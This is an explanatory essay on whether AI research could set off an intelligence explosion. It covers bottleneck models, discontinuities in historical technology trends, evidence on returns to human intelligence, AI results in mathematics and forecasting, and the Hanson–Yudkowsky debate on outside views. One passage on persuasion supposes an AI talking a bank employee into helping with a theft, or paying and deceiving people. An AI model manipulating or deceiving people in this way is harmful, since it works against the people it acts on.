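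These estimates probably overstate researchers' contribution, since AI companies' computing power also grew rapidly over the same years. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which may be one of the main limits on an explosion. It also can't describe AI research done without people, and it treats an AI with far better judgement than any human scientist as just a more efficient worker. Allowing for these two possibilities could make an explosion more likely.

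### How unautomated tasks limit progress

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that people should talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence" and ask what else is scarce when intelligence is plentiful. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) built a model to answer this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In the model, a laboratory has a fixed budget to spend on many tasks, some of which machines can do, and it must complete all of them to make progress.

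The result depends on how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest, which Jones measures with a number called *θ*. If *θ* is one, doing one task brilliantly makes up for doing another badly. Jones mostly uses −1, which makes the slow tasks count for much more. Suppose machines take up a share *s* of the laboratory's spending and become *x* times as productive. With *θ* at −1, progress speeds up by a factor of

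1 / (1 − *s*(1 − 1/√*x*))²

Roughly a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If *s* is one third, machines that are ten times as productive make progress 1.7 times as fast, and machines that are a hundred times as productive make it twice as fast. The limit, with infinitely productive machines, is 2.25 times as fast. Without the square, the limit would be 1.5 times; the square raises it because the laboratory can move the money it saves to the slow tasks.

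Much of that spending also pays for things like microscopes and particle accelerators, which better AI would not improve. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, the limit falls to 1.44.

The table shows the limits if AI is infinitely good at every task that machines perform. AI can do much more by taking over work that people do now.

| Share of current human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
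|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

In this model, the range of tasks an AI can do matters more than how well it does them. To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the tasks humans do, however capable it was. If it took over 80 per cent, being about ten times as productive would be enough.

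This fits better with Tadepalli's model than it may seem, because Jones calculates the limit for a given share of automated tasks, while Tadepalli's capability condition concerns how quickly that limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. For example, a limit of four would soon rise if AI quickly took over half of the remaining tasks.

Jones has some evidence for such strong bottlenecks. A 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields put the typical value of *θ* at about −1, though it compared members of research teams rather than people and machines. Jones adds that a computer can do a statistical calculation in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly as fast. AlphaFold made it much easier to predict the shape of a protein, but drug development still requires many other steps.

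The model's main weakness is that its list of tasks is fixed. A clever researcher may avoid a slow task altogether, for example by proving that an experiment is unnecessary. New tools also often create new work for people. Jones expects the effects to differ widely between fields, with enormous gains in pure mathematics and perhaps only modest ones in particle physics.

Modest gains could still add up to a great deal. If productivity grew by 2.6 per cent a year instead of 1.8, living standards would rise about 47-fold over 150 years instead of about 15-fold. But people would have far more time to adapt than they would in an intelligence explosion.

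### Evidence from coding and research work

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI can already do much of the work. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

Jones's formula can produce a gap of this size. If programmers became 2.8 times as productive at coding, and coding made up 30 per cent of the cost of a release, the number of releases would rise by about 30 per cent. The cost share is only illustrative, since nobody measured it. Some of the extra code may also have been trivial, or developers may have put more changes into each release. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat the amount of code that AI writes as a measure of progress.

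There is less evidence on research itself. Jones points to PaperBench, a 2025 test that splits the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI could do 21 per cent of them. A single score like this is weak evidence about Tadepalli's capability condition, which depends on how fast the human share of research is shrinking rather than how large it is now.

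In 2026 Anthropic sorted its own work on developing models into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each one. But it published only overall shares, so Tadepalli could not use the ratings and used METR's time horizons instead.

### Can AI research produce general ability?

Even if AI took over all of AI research, the systems it produced might be good at little else. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data for their models to practise most kinds of work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people target it. Reed expects an isolated group of AI researchers to produce systems whose ever higher test scores do not carry over to the outside world.

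Programming is an exception, in Reed's view, because the code on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions of the work and advice about it. Training an AI on these is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Reed adds that even an AI that learned far more from each example would gain nothing if it had no examples.

Developers could try to simulate the missing practice, but Reed doubts that they could tell whether the simulation was working. Human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark. Customers are even harder to simulate, because they often don't know what they want until someone offers it to them. This is close to Hayek's argument against central planning. Reed concludes that AI will have to learn most jobs by doing them, so companies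 will have to deploy it across the economy first.

One objection is that AI might not need to practise each job in advance if it could learn new ones as fast as people do. People evolved without ever running a company, and some learn to do it well. Reed answers that researchers would need a wide range of real problems to find out whether one way of learning was better than another. This answer is the weakest part of the argument, because programming, mathematics and games already supply a wide range of problems, and nobody knows whether learning skills developed on these would carry over to other jobs.

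Reed admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess. AI companies also already have many customers, so their systems are less isolated than Reed assumes. If Reed is right, AI would gain general ability as fast as businesses adopt it and share their data, which could still be fairly fast. There is also little reassurance in the argument about fields where a computer can check the results, because an AI could practise those inside the data centre.

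### Small steps or large jumps?

The models of research effort treat progress as smooth, but inventions come in different sizes, and their size affects how far one developer could pull ahead. If progress consists of thousands of small improvements, competitors will find many of them too, and keeping any one of them secret brings little advantage. Hanson took this view in his debate with Yudkowsky, who thought a few deep insights could matter far more.

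AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for large jumps in 38 historical trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years early it arrived, compared with the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports ten jumps that were clearly outside the trend and brought at least 100 years of progress at once. On average, such jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in a trend, and the rest came in smaller steps.

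Even 14 per cent is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose many of the trends after someone suggested they contained a jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* considers 50 technologies and estimates that about four would show a large, robust jump, but warns that this may also be too many.

Jumps were more common in single features of a product than in measures of its overall value. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its cargo holds and ran it at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid the same year, carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took over a week. But a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Grace counted an average of 4.6 jumps of all sizes per trend in 16 trends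 in product features, compared with 0.7 per trend in the other 22. This supports Christiano's view that usefulness tends to improve more smoothly than any one feature.

Some jumps happened when steady progress reached the point where it became useful. Aeroplanes got steadily faster after 1903, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When two British airmen did this in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Anyone who had followed both the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted this. AI could produce a similar surprise if it improved gradually at every part of a job but was of little use until it could do the whole job.

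Nuclear explosives are the clearest case of a large jump. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on developing the bomb.

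Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion, so even this jump disappears if we measure explosive power per dollar. But they allowed one aircraft to destroy a city, which mattered more in a conflict than their cost-effectiveness.

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warns against confusing this jump in explosive power with Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and a nuclear pile. The jump was a break in a historical trend, while the comparison concerns how a single system can go from almost inert to highly reactive. An AI could take off in that way without any sudden discovery by its developers, and a sudden discovery need not start a self-sustaining loop.

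A jump may also mark the start of faster progress. By 1960 the best nuclear weapons were about five million times as powerful as TNT, more than a thousand times the 1945 figure. In Grace's data, 15 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, competitors would have to catch up with a developer that had jumped ahead and was now progressing faster than before.

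## Are people already close to the limit of useful intelligence?

People are clearly not close to the limit in mathematics and chess, because AI systems have already done things that the best of them could not. The answer is less clear for predicting world events, where AI has only recently caught up with expert forecasters and may not be able to go much further. If most useful tasks have a limit just above the human level, even very rapid AI research would soon run into it.

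### The case for a ceiling

In his newsletter, Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith asks why daily life has hardly changed and productivity growth has been decent but not amazing, even though AI now outperforms people at a wide range of mental work. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as governance. Others suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns.

One of them is François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do. In March 2026 he objected to the idea that intelligence is like height and can keep increasing, so that a future AI might have an IQ of 10,000. He regards intelligence as a conversion ratio, roughly the amount of skill a mind gets out of a given amount of experience, and thinks this ratio has a best possible value. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, because each improvement matters less as the ball gets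 closer to a perfect sphere. Chollet accepts that even clever people fall somewhat short of the optimum, and that machines will also think faster and forget nothing, but he thinks people can mostly get these advantages from external tools.

Knowing that a ratio has a limit is not enough to work out how close anyone is to it. The first steam engines turned less than 1 per cent of the heat from their coal into useful work, and modern power stations convert over 40 per cent. An engineer in 1712 who knew that no engine could exceed 100 per cent could not have concluded from this that engines were already close to their limit.

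The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more testable claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI can greatly outperform people on relatively few real tasks. On many others, they argue, people are already close to the irreducible error, which is high. Irreducible error is the part of a prediction error that no reasoner could remove with the information available.

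Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The best anyone can do is to say heads every time and be right on 70 per cent of tosses. A genius who knows the bias does no better than anyone else who knows it. Forecasters usually give probabilities, and a common way to score them is to square the gap between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the average penalty is

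*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

A forecaster can reduce only the second part. Someone who always says 60 per cent for this coin has an average penalty of 0.22, compared with 0.21 for a perfect forecaster. Removing all the avoidable error therefore improves the score by less than 5 per cent.

But people near the limit of accuracy can still gain a great deal from being slightly more accurate than their competitors. Suppose everyone else believes the 60 per cent figure and sells 60-cent tickets that pay $1 if the coin lands heads. A person who knows the true bias and stakes a quarter of their money on every toss would typically have nearly nine times their starting money after 100 tosses.

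The limit also depends on what information is available. A high-speed camera that filmed the coin leaving the thumb might make the toss much easier to predict, and a cleverer forecaster might think of using one.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that people owe their power more to technology than to biology, and that AI is not more intelligent in any useful sense than people working with AI. The second claim is hard to dispute, because a person with an AI can always match it by copying its answers. But it doesn't settle whether the person or the AI would be doing the thinking. In chess, by their own account, the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

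### Do the benefits of higher test scores level off?

We can test one version of this limit by comparing people. If more intelligence stopped helping somewhere within the human range, people with very high test scores should do no better than people with fairly high ones.

Brown, Wai and Chabris looked for such a threshold in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021). Using four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, they compared test scores from youth with later work, education, health and social life. They found no threshold, although popular accounts sometimes put one at an IQ of 100 or 120. Most outcomes either improved in a straight line with test scores or hardly depended on them. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained, on average, only another 0.1 per cent of the differences between people.

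Money is a partial exception. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* reports that people with average scores had the most debt. It also reports that savings rose faster at higher levels of ability, though this acceleration disappeared once the researchers adjusted for income. Both relationships curved mostly at the extremes of ability.

The evidence shows that the benefits continue as IQ rises, but a straight line on the IQ scale doesn't prove constant returns to ability. Test makers set the scores to follow a bell curve around 100, which makes an IQ score a kind of ranking. Nobody knows whether going from 130 to 145 takes the same increase in ability as going from 100 to 115.

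Ordinary tests also can't separate people at the very top, who get nearly every question right. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth avoided this by giving 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university entrance exam. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports on more than 2,300 of them, all in the top 1 per cent of ability for their age. Over 25 years later, the top quarter were much more likely than the bottom quarter to have achieved rare successes such as a doctorate, a patent or a very high income.

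*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) followed another group, 380 children from the top 1 in 10,000, into their thirties. Just over half had earned doctorates, including medical and law degrees, compared with about a quarter of the study's earlier participants from the top 1 per cent and about 1 per cent of the general population. The rate was about 26 times as high in the top 1 per cent as in the general population, but only doubled between the top 1 per cent and the top 1 in 10,000. That smaller increase is weak evidence of sharply diminishing returns, because the rate cannot exceed 100 per cent and a doctorate doesn't require one-in-10,000 ability.

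Other things clearly mattered too. About 14 per cent of this group held a patent, compared with 27 per cent of a comparison group from leading science and engineering graduate programmes, whose members had already chosen careers in which people invent things. High-scoring children may also have had more encouragement or better schools. But Lubinski and Benbow report that similar differences remained after researchers allowed for education level and the standing of people's universities.

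Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed the related idea that extra ability stops helping creativity beyond some point, and found little consistent support for it. Several studies that reported a threshold were small, and they disagreed about where it was. The review is not fully independent of the 2021 threshold study or the research into precocious youth, since Jonathan Wai worked on all three.

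### The plateau in Swedish earnings

The best-known evidence for levelling off comes from Sweden. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the test scores of 59,000 military conscripts with their later wages. Higher earners had higher scores up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average score stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The men took the test at 18 or 19, and the researchers measured their earnings between 35 and 45, according to CORDIS's *Do you make much more money than others because you're smarter?*

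In a preliminary note, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis with similar Finnish records and found no plateau. The average test result was at about the 60th percentile for men at the 80th percentile of earnings, about the 68th for men at the 90th, and the 80th for men in the top 1 per cent. Terviö could not explain why the two countries differed.

Even if the Swedish plateau is real, it describes the average ability of people at each wage, while returns to intelligence are about the average wage of people at each level of ability. Ability can level off among top earners even when very able people are much more likely to become top earners. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 are very able. Thirty of them get well-paid jobs, as do 90 of the other 900, so a quarter of the well-paid are very able. One in ten of the well-paid then gets an enormous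 salary by luck, including three very able people and nine others. Very able people are still a quarter of this group, but they were three times as likely as the others in the town to end up in it.

Terviö reversed the comparison, looking at earnings by level of ability, and found that earnings rose across the whole range, slightly faster near the top. The pattern was more extreme for inventions. About 7 per cent of men with the highest score on the spatial part of the test became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median.

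### Von Neumann and the human range

John von Neumann's brain was built like anyone else's, yet he did major work in quantum mechanics, game theory, computer design and the physics of nuclear weapons. Brain size explains little of the difference between people's test scores, so a much larger brain probably doesn't account for his ability. The von Neumann argument is that if a small variation on the usual design can produce such a mind, the usual mind must be well below the limit. It would also be a strange coincidence if the limit were exactly at his level.

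However, fame is a poor way to select evidence. Von Neumann had private tutors as a child and began his career when quantum mechanics was new. Few people have heard of anyone equally able who lacked such advantages. The research on precocious children is more reliable because the researchers chose the children by their scores and then waited to see what they would do. It supports the same conclusion, though the differences are smaller.

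A second weakness is that the range of human intelligence may be narrow. All people share the same basic brain design, so the gap between an average person and von Neumann could be small compared with the gap between von Neumann and a possible AI. In that case, studies of people can't rule out a ceiling slightly above him. But a narrow range would also make the returns look steeper, because a small difference in intelligence would have gone with a large difference in achievement.

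Suppose, as a simple model of inheritance, that 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, everyone has an even chance of getting the better version of each, and their effects add up. People then have 5,000 of the better versions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. A one-in-a-billion person, six standard deviations above average, has only about 5,300. A person with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average. The effects would almost certainly stop adding up long before that point, so the figure of 100 means little in itself, but in this model the best human mind so far could be far below the best possible one, even without a new brain design.

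Von Neumann's career also shows that ability does not turn directly into power. He advised the American government on nuclear weapons, but generals and elected politicians decided what to do with them.

### What chess ratings measure

Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception because it rewards fast calculation far more than most work does. But speed can't fully explain computers' strength at chess, since Deep Rybka 3 had a much higher rating than Deep Blue while using less computing power.

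Forecasters often cite game-playing programs as an example of diminishing returns, because each doubling of computing power raises a program's rating by roughly the same amount. But how steep the decline looks depends on the scale. Suppose each doubling adds 60 points. The table shows how a program would then score against a copy of itself with the original computing power, counting a draw as half a point.

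| Doublings | Computing power | Rating gain | Odds in its favour | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 60 | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| 5 | 32 times | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The odds grow with about the square root of computing power (an elasticity of 0.5), so returns diminish much more gently by that measure than by the ratings. But the share of points barely changes after the first ten doublings, because the program already wins nearly every game. A forecaster who looked only at results against a weak opponent would conclude that extra computing power had become useless, although it would still help a lot against a strong one.

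Chess has a ceiling. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so one flawless program could not beat another. Chollet's ball describes play near this ceiling well, but people are far below it. No person has ever reached a rating of 2,900, which is about 300 points below Deep Rybka 3's. Ratings of people and programs aren't exactly comparable, but with a gap of that size the program would score about 85 per cent of the points, and later programs are stronger still.

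### Better thinking or more of it?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it while working with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

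Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for well over a century, so human mathematics had not reached the limit of what was possible. It is less clear whether Claude thought better than they had or simply did more thinking. The proof's seventeen million lines suggest it did more, but a version of only 76,000 lines appeared five days later. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions. A person writing 100 lines a day could type the shorter one in about two years, so the main obstacle must have been finding the argument rather than writing it down.

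However, the length of a proof doesn't show how many attempts failed first. Lean rejects wrong steps automatically, so a fast system can try a great many. Alpöge also guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, mentions that people working without AI announced a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis on the same day. If that proof is right, the problem was within human reach, and Claude's success is weaker evidence that it can think of things people can't.

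The Jacobian conjecture is a better example of insight. It concerned when a set of polynomial formulas has an inverse of the same kind, and it had been open for 87 years when AI found a counterexample in 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that anyone can check the counterexample very quickly, but brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Faster trial and error is therefore a poor explanation for the result.

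Cryptography provides a third case. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers should be unable to forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved its key strength, which is measured in bits. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts the work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

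The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run. The same money would pay a specialist on $200 an hour for 500 hours, about three months of full-time work. The reviewers had probably spent longer than that between them, which suggests that the model did more than supply cheap labour. But they may have spent little of that time on this kind of weakness, and they might have found the attack with another year. The difference would hardly have mattered to anyone relying on HAWK, because a forged signature works equally well whether the attack came from insight or patience.

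### AI against expert forecasters

None of these results refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, who were mainly writing about tasks with a lot of irreducible error. They predicted, for example, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs the most direct test, in which a team of the best AI programs competes against a team of professional forecasters. The AI team scores zero if the teams do equally well and below zero if the professionals do better. The scores in the table come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

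| Season | AI team's score against professionals | Statistically clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The latest gap could easily be luck, since a gap at least that large would occur about 94 per cent of the time if the two teams were equally good. Four of the ten professionals beat every AI in the summer, so the best people still have an edge over the best single programs. But professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

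AI did even better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate seasonal contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) noted in August that AI programs held five of the top ten places, and *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in September that an AI had won for the first time. A year before his August article, de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He has since changed his mind, though he works with an AI forecasting company and so is not a neutral observer. Winning a single contest also takes some luck, for people as well as AI.

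ForecastBench, another test, provides similar evidence. In July 2026 its operator, the Forecasting Research Institute, announced that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. The institute planned a new human round for the autumn. Some researchers have claimed outright victories for AI after testing it on past events, but *AI forecasting in 2026* questions these claims because information about the outcomes can leak into the test.

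The results fit the prediction so far, but two seasons of near equality are too few to tell whether it is right. Both sides would expect AI to match people at some point. If people are near the limit, AI scores should now level off, and if they aren't, AI should pull ahead over the next few seasons.

Prediction markets are another place to look for the limit. On some ForecastBench questions, entrants can see the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 human and AI forecasters tested by 11 August had done worse than they would have by copying that price, and none had reliably beaten it. This suggests that the prices are hard to improve on, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

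It does not show that the prices are perfect. In the coin example, the perfect forecaster's lead would clearly stand out from luck only after about 340 tosses, and testing hundreds of forecasters at once requires even stronger evidence. An advantage too small for ForecastBench to detect could make someone rich. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, start-up founders say that their AI forecasters are already making large trading profits. The blog's author believes them, though founders have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

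### Which tasks leave room for improvement?

The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, thinks of reasoning as a way to fill the gaps between known facts. In mathematics, programming and most administrative work, the gaps follow regular patterns and people can check the answers, so a better reasoner can fill many of them. Most of the world consists of complex systems, where the missing facts have to come from observation.

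In chaotic systems, the returns to better prediction can fall fast. Suppose a small error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the atmosphere twice as accurately then makes the forecast useful for two more days, and measuring it a thousand times as accurately adds only about twenty. More intelligence can't replace the measurements, but it is useful for more than prediction. An engineer can design a roof that withstands next month's storm without foreseeing it, and a party can run a better campaign without forecasting the election.

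Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not greatly outdo people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. They point out that existing tests involve only small requests, such as stating a belief or giving up a £20 bonus to charity. Success in these tests doesn't show that an AI could talk a bank employee into helping with a theft. Even if AI never became much more persuasive than people, that would not show a general limit on useful intelligence, because an AI could also pay people or deceive them.

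Smith suspects that everyday judgement has little room for improvement. He writes that talking to Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like any other fairly clever person when discussing where to have lunch. If people's tastes vary from day to day, no adviser can do much better than a sensible friend.

Some fields may look random only because people can't hold enough detail in mind. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind human conversation and made little progress. Language models then learned to converse without anyone discovering such principles. Smith calls regularities too detailed for people to hold in mind "cloud laws", and wonders whether economies, plasmas and turbulent air follow them too. If they do, part of what now seems irreducible is just a human limitation. People working together with ordinary tools could not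 make up for this limitation, contrary to what Chollet expects, because they can pass on only the patterns they can notice and explain.

AI could also achieve a great deal without thinking better than people. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody at Zeiss could write down how to make them, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread across the workforce. Smith expects AI systems connected to a factory's sensors to discover such tricks quickly by trying lots of small changes and keeping the ones that work. The systems would need to process a lot of data fast but would not need to be cleverer than the staff.

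## How should comparisons that disagree be weighed?

A comparison should count for more if its result would be much more likely under one view of the returns to intelligence than under another. Comparisons with a common cause should not count as separate evidence. Forecasters rarely work this out explicitly, and more often argue about which past cases advanced AI resembles. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to choose the cases. Hanson preferred to extrapolate from measured history, while Yudkowsky wanted to find the causes behind that history and ask whether AI would change them. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-built AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 per cent, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 per cent.

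### The outside view

An outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out, ignoring whatever makes the new case seem special. An inside view works from those special details. Psychologists have good evidence that the outside view predicts better for everyday plans. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. In another experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail made more optimistic forecasts than people who only gave a date, but finished no earlier.

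*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) takes an outside view of economic history as a whole. It divides the past into eras in which output doubled at regular intervals, each ending when a new way of living brought a much shorter doubling time. For the time before humans, Hanson uses the size of the largest animal brains instead of output. The table combines figures from that paper and his later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008).

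| Era | Began | Doubling time | Number of doublings | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million years ago | 34 million years | 16 | – |
| Hunting | 2 million years ago | 230,000 years | 9 | about 150 times |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years | 7 | about 250 times |
| Industry | a few centuries ago | 15 years | 10 by 2008 | 60 times |

If the next era brought a similar speed-up, the world economy would double within weeks or months. In 2008 Hanson gave a range of a week to a month, but dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks to three months. His range fits better with the six-year doubling time that his earlier paper estimated for industry once it fully takes over. The industrial era had already gone through more doublings than the hunting or farming eras, so a new era looked overdue. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as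 the growth of brains did, the change should come around 2075.

Three speed-ups are little evidence for such a remarkable forecast, and one of them compares brain sizes with human populations. The early data are also very thin. Only two of the 54 points in Hanson's series come from before 10,000 BC: about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million in 750,000 BC. The geneticists he relied on said only that they could not reject steady growth over this period.

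The answer also depends on the type of curve. Hanson fitted one model that adds up four growing economies and another that combines three, allowing each to help or replace the one before. They fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent, but the first implies a next doubling time of between 18 days and four years, and the second between 9 and 16 days. Hanson prefers the second, but the first predicted better when he fitted both to data from before 1900. Output grew 37-fold by 2000, compared with the 35-fold growth predicted by the first model and the 22-fold growth predicted by the second.

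Other researchers see a single continuous acceleration where Hanson sees separate eras. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a review by Ben Garfinkel, points out that the single-acceleration reading is also an outside view. The commenter adds that most of these studies never specify how the errors should behave, so it isn't clear what it would mean for one curve to fit better than another. Garfinkel suspects that pre-industrial growth was too messy to fit any simple curve.

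Someone who trusts none of these models could still take the "ignorance perspective" described in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Growth has sped up enormously over history, so it would be rash to rule out another speed-up. The data support little more than that. Hanson was less certain than his precise figures suggest. He told Yudkowsky there was a 25% to 50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

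### When the causes change

Yudkowsky's main objection would apply even if the data were excellent. He compared extrapolating past growth to a mistake in economics that Robert Lucas described in 1976, in an argument now known as the Lucas critique.

The Phillips curve was a well-measured relationship in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. Governments seemed able to get more jobs by accepting higher inflation, but those jobs would not last. If workers agree to their wages expecting prices to rise by 2 per cent, and prices rise by 5, employers earn more from each worker and hire more people. But if the central bank deliberately keeps inflation at 5 per cent, workers come to expect it and ask for wages to match, so the extra jobs disappear while the inflation remains.

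The curve had held while the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was trying to restrain inflation. When the Federal Reserve stopped in order to reduce unemployment, people changed their expectations and the curve shifted. By the mid-1970s the country had both high inflation and high unemployment. Lucas concluded that to predict the effects of a new policy, economists have to model things the policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

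In forecasts about AI, the mind doing the research changes. Yudkowsky once raised this with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose graph extended Moore's law at the same pace through the dates when $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain, a thousand brains and a billion brains. Yudkowsky asked why the pace would stay the same once such powerful minds existed. Kurzweil answered that those minds would keep the trend going. He seemed to mean that chips would get harder to improve at the same rate as their designers got smarter, though he was replying on the spot and may have changed his mind since.

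Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match. If human engineers need 18 months to double the speed of a chip, engineers running on those chips should need only nine months for the next doubling. He didn't believe the exact numbers, but he thought much faster engineers would make faster progress.

A commenter on *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky's 2008 post on this argument, objected that computers already help to design chips, and that the doubling time had not fallen even though each generation needed more of this help than the last. Chip research also needed ever more people to keep up the pace, so the difficulty did rise along with the resources, much as Kurzweil supposed. But companies could choose how much to spend. Yudkowsky raises the possibility that Intel adjusted its research budget to meet the industry's expectations, which would explain the steady pace without any law of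 nature. If companies kept the pace steady by hiring, it might not stay steady once engineers think a million times faster.

Yudkowsky calls his method a "weak inside view" because it supports only rough conclusions, and only where the evidence is lopsided. A forecaster can use it to conclude that progress should speed up, but not to determine whether it will become twice as fast or a thousand times as fast. This seriously limits its use for estimating the returns to intelligence.

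### Are new theories too easy to invent?

In the debate that he and Yudkowsky later published, Hanson replied that it is "way too easy" to invent new theories and abstractions. He wanted people to test them first on familiar subjects with plenty of evidence. For example, a theory of how Einstein made his great discoveries should also explain ordinary insights, because there are too few people like Einstein to test it on. Hundreds of economists had spent decades checking ideas about growth against data, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out many of his ideas alone.

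Hanson also disliked the contrast between surface trends and deep causes, because whether a feature is superficial depends on your purpose. A hammer's colour is superficial if you have to carry it around, but important if you want to hang it on the wall. He thought the same was true of comparisons with AI, and that the growth of past economies was relevant to the growth of a future one.

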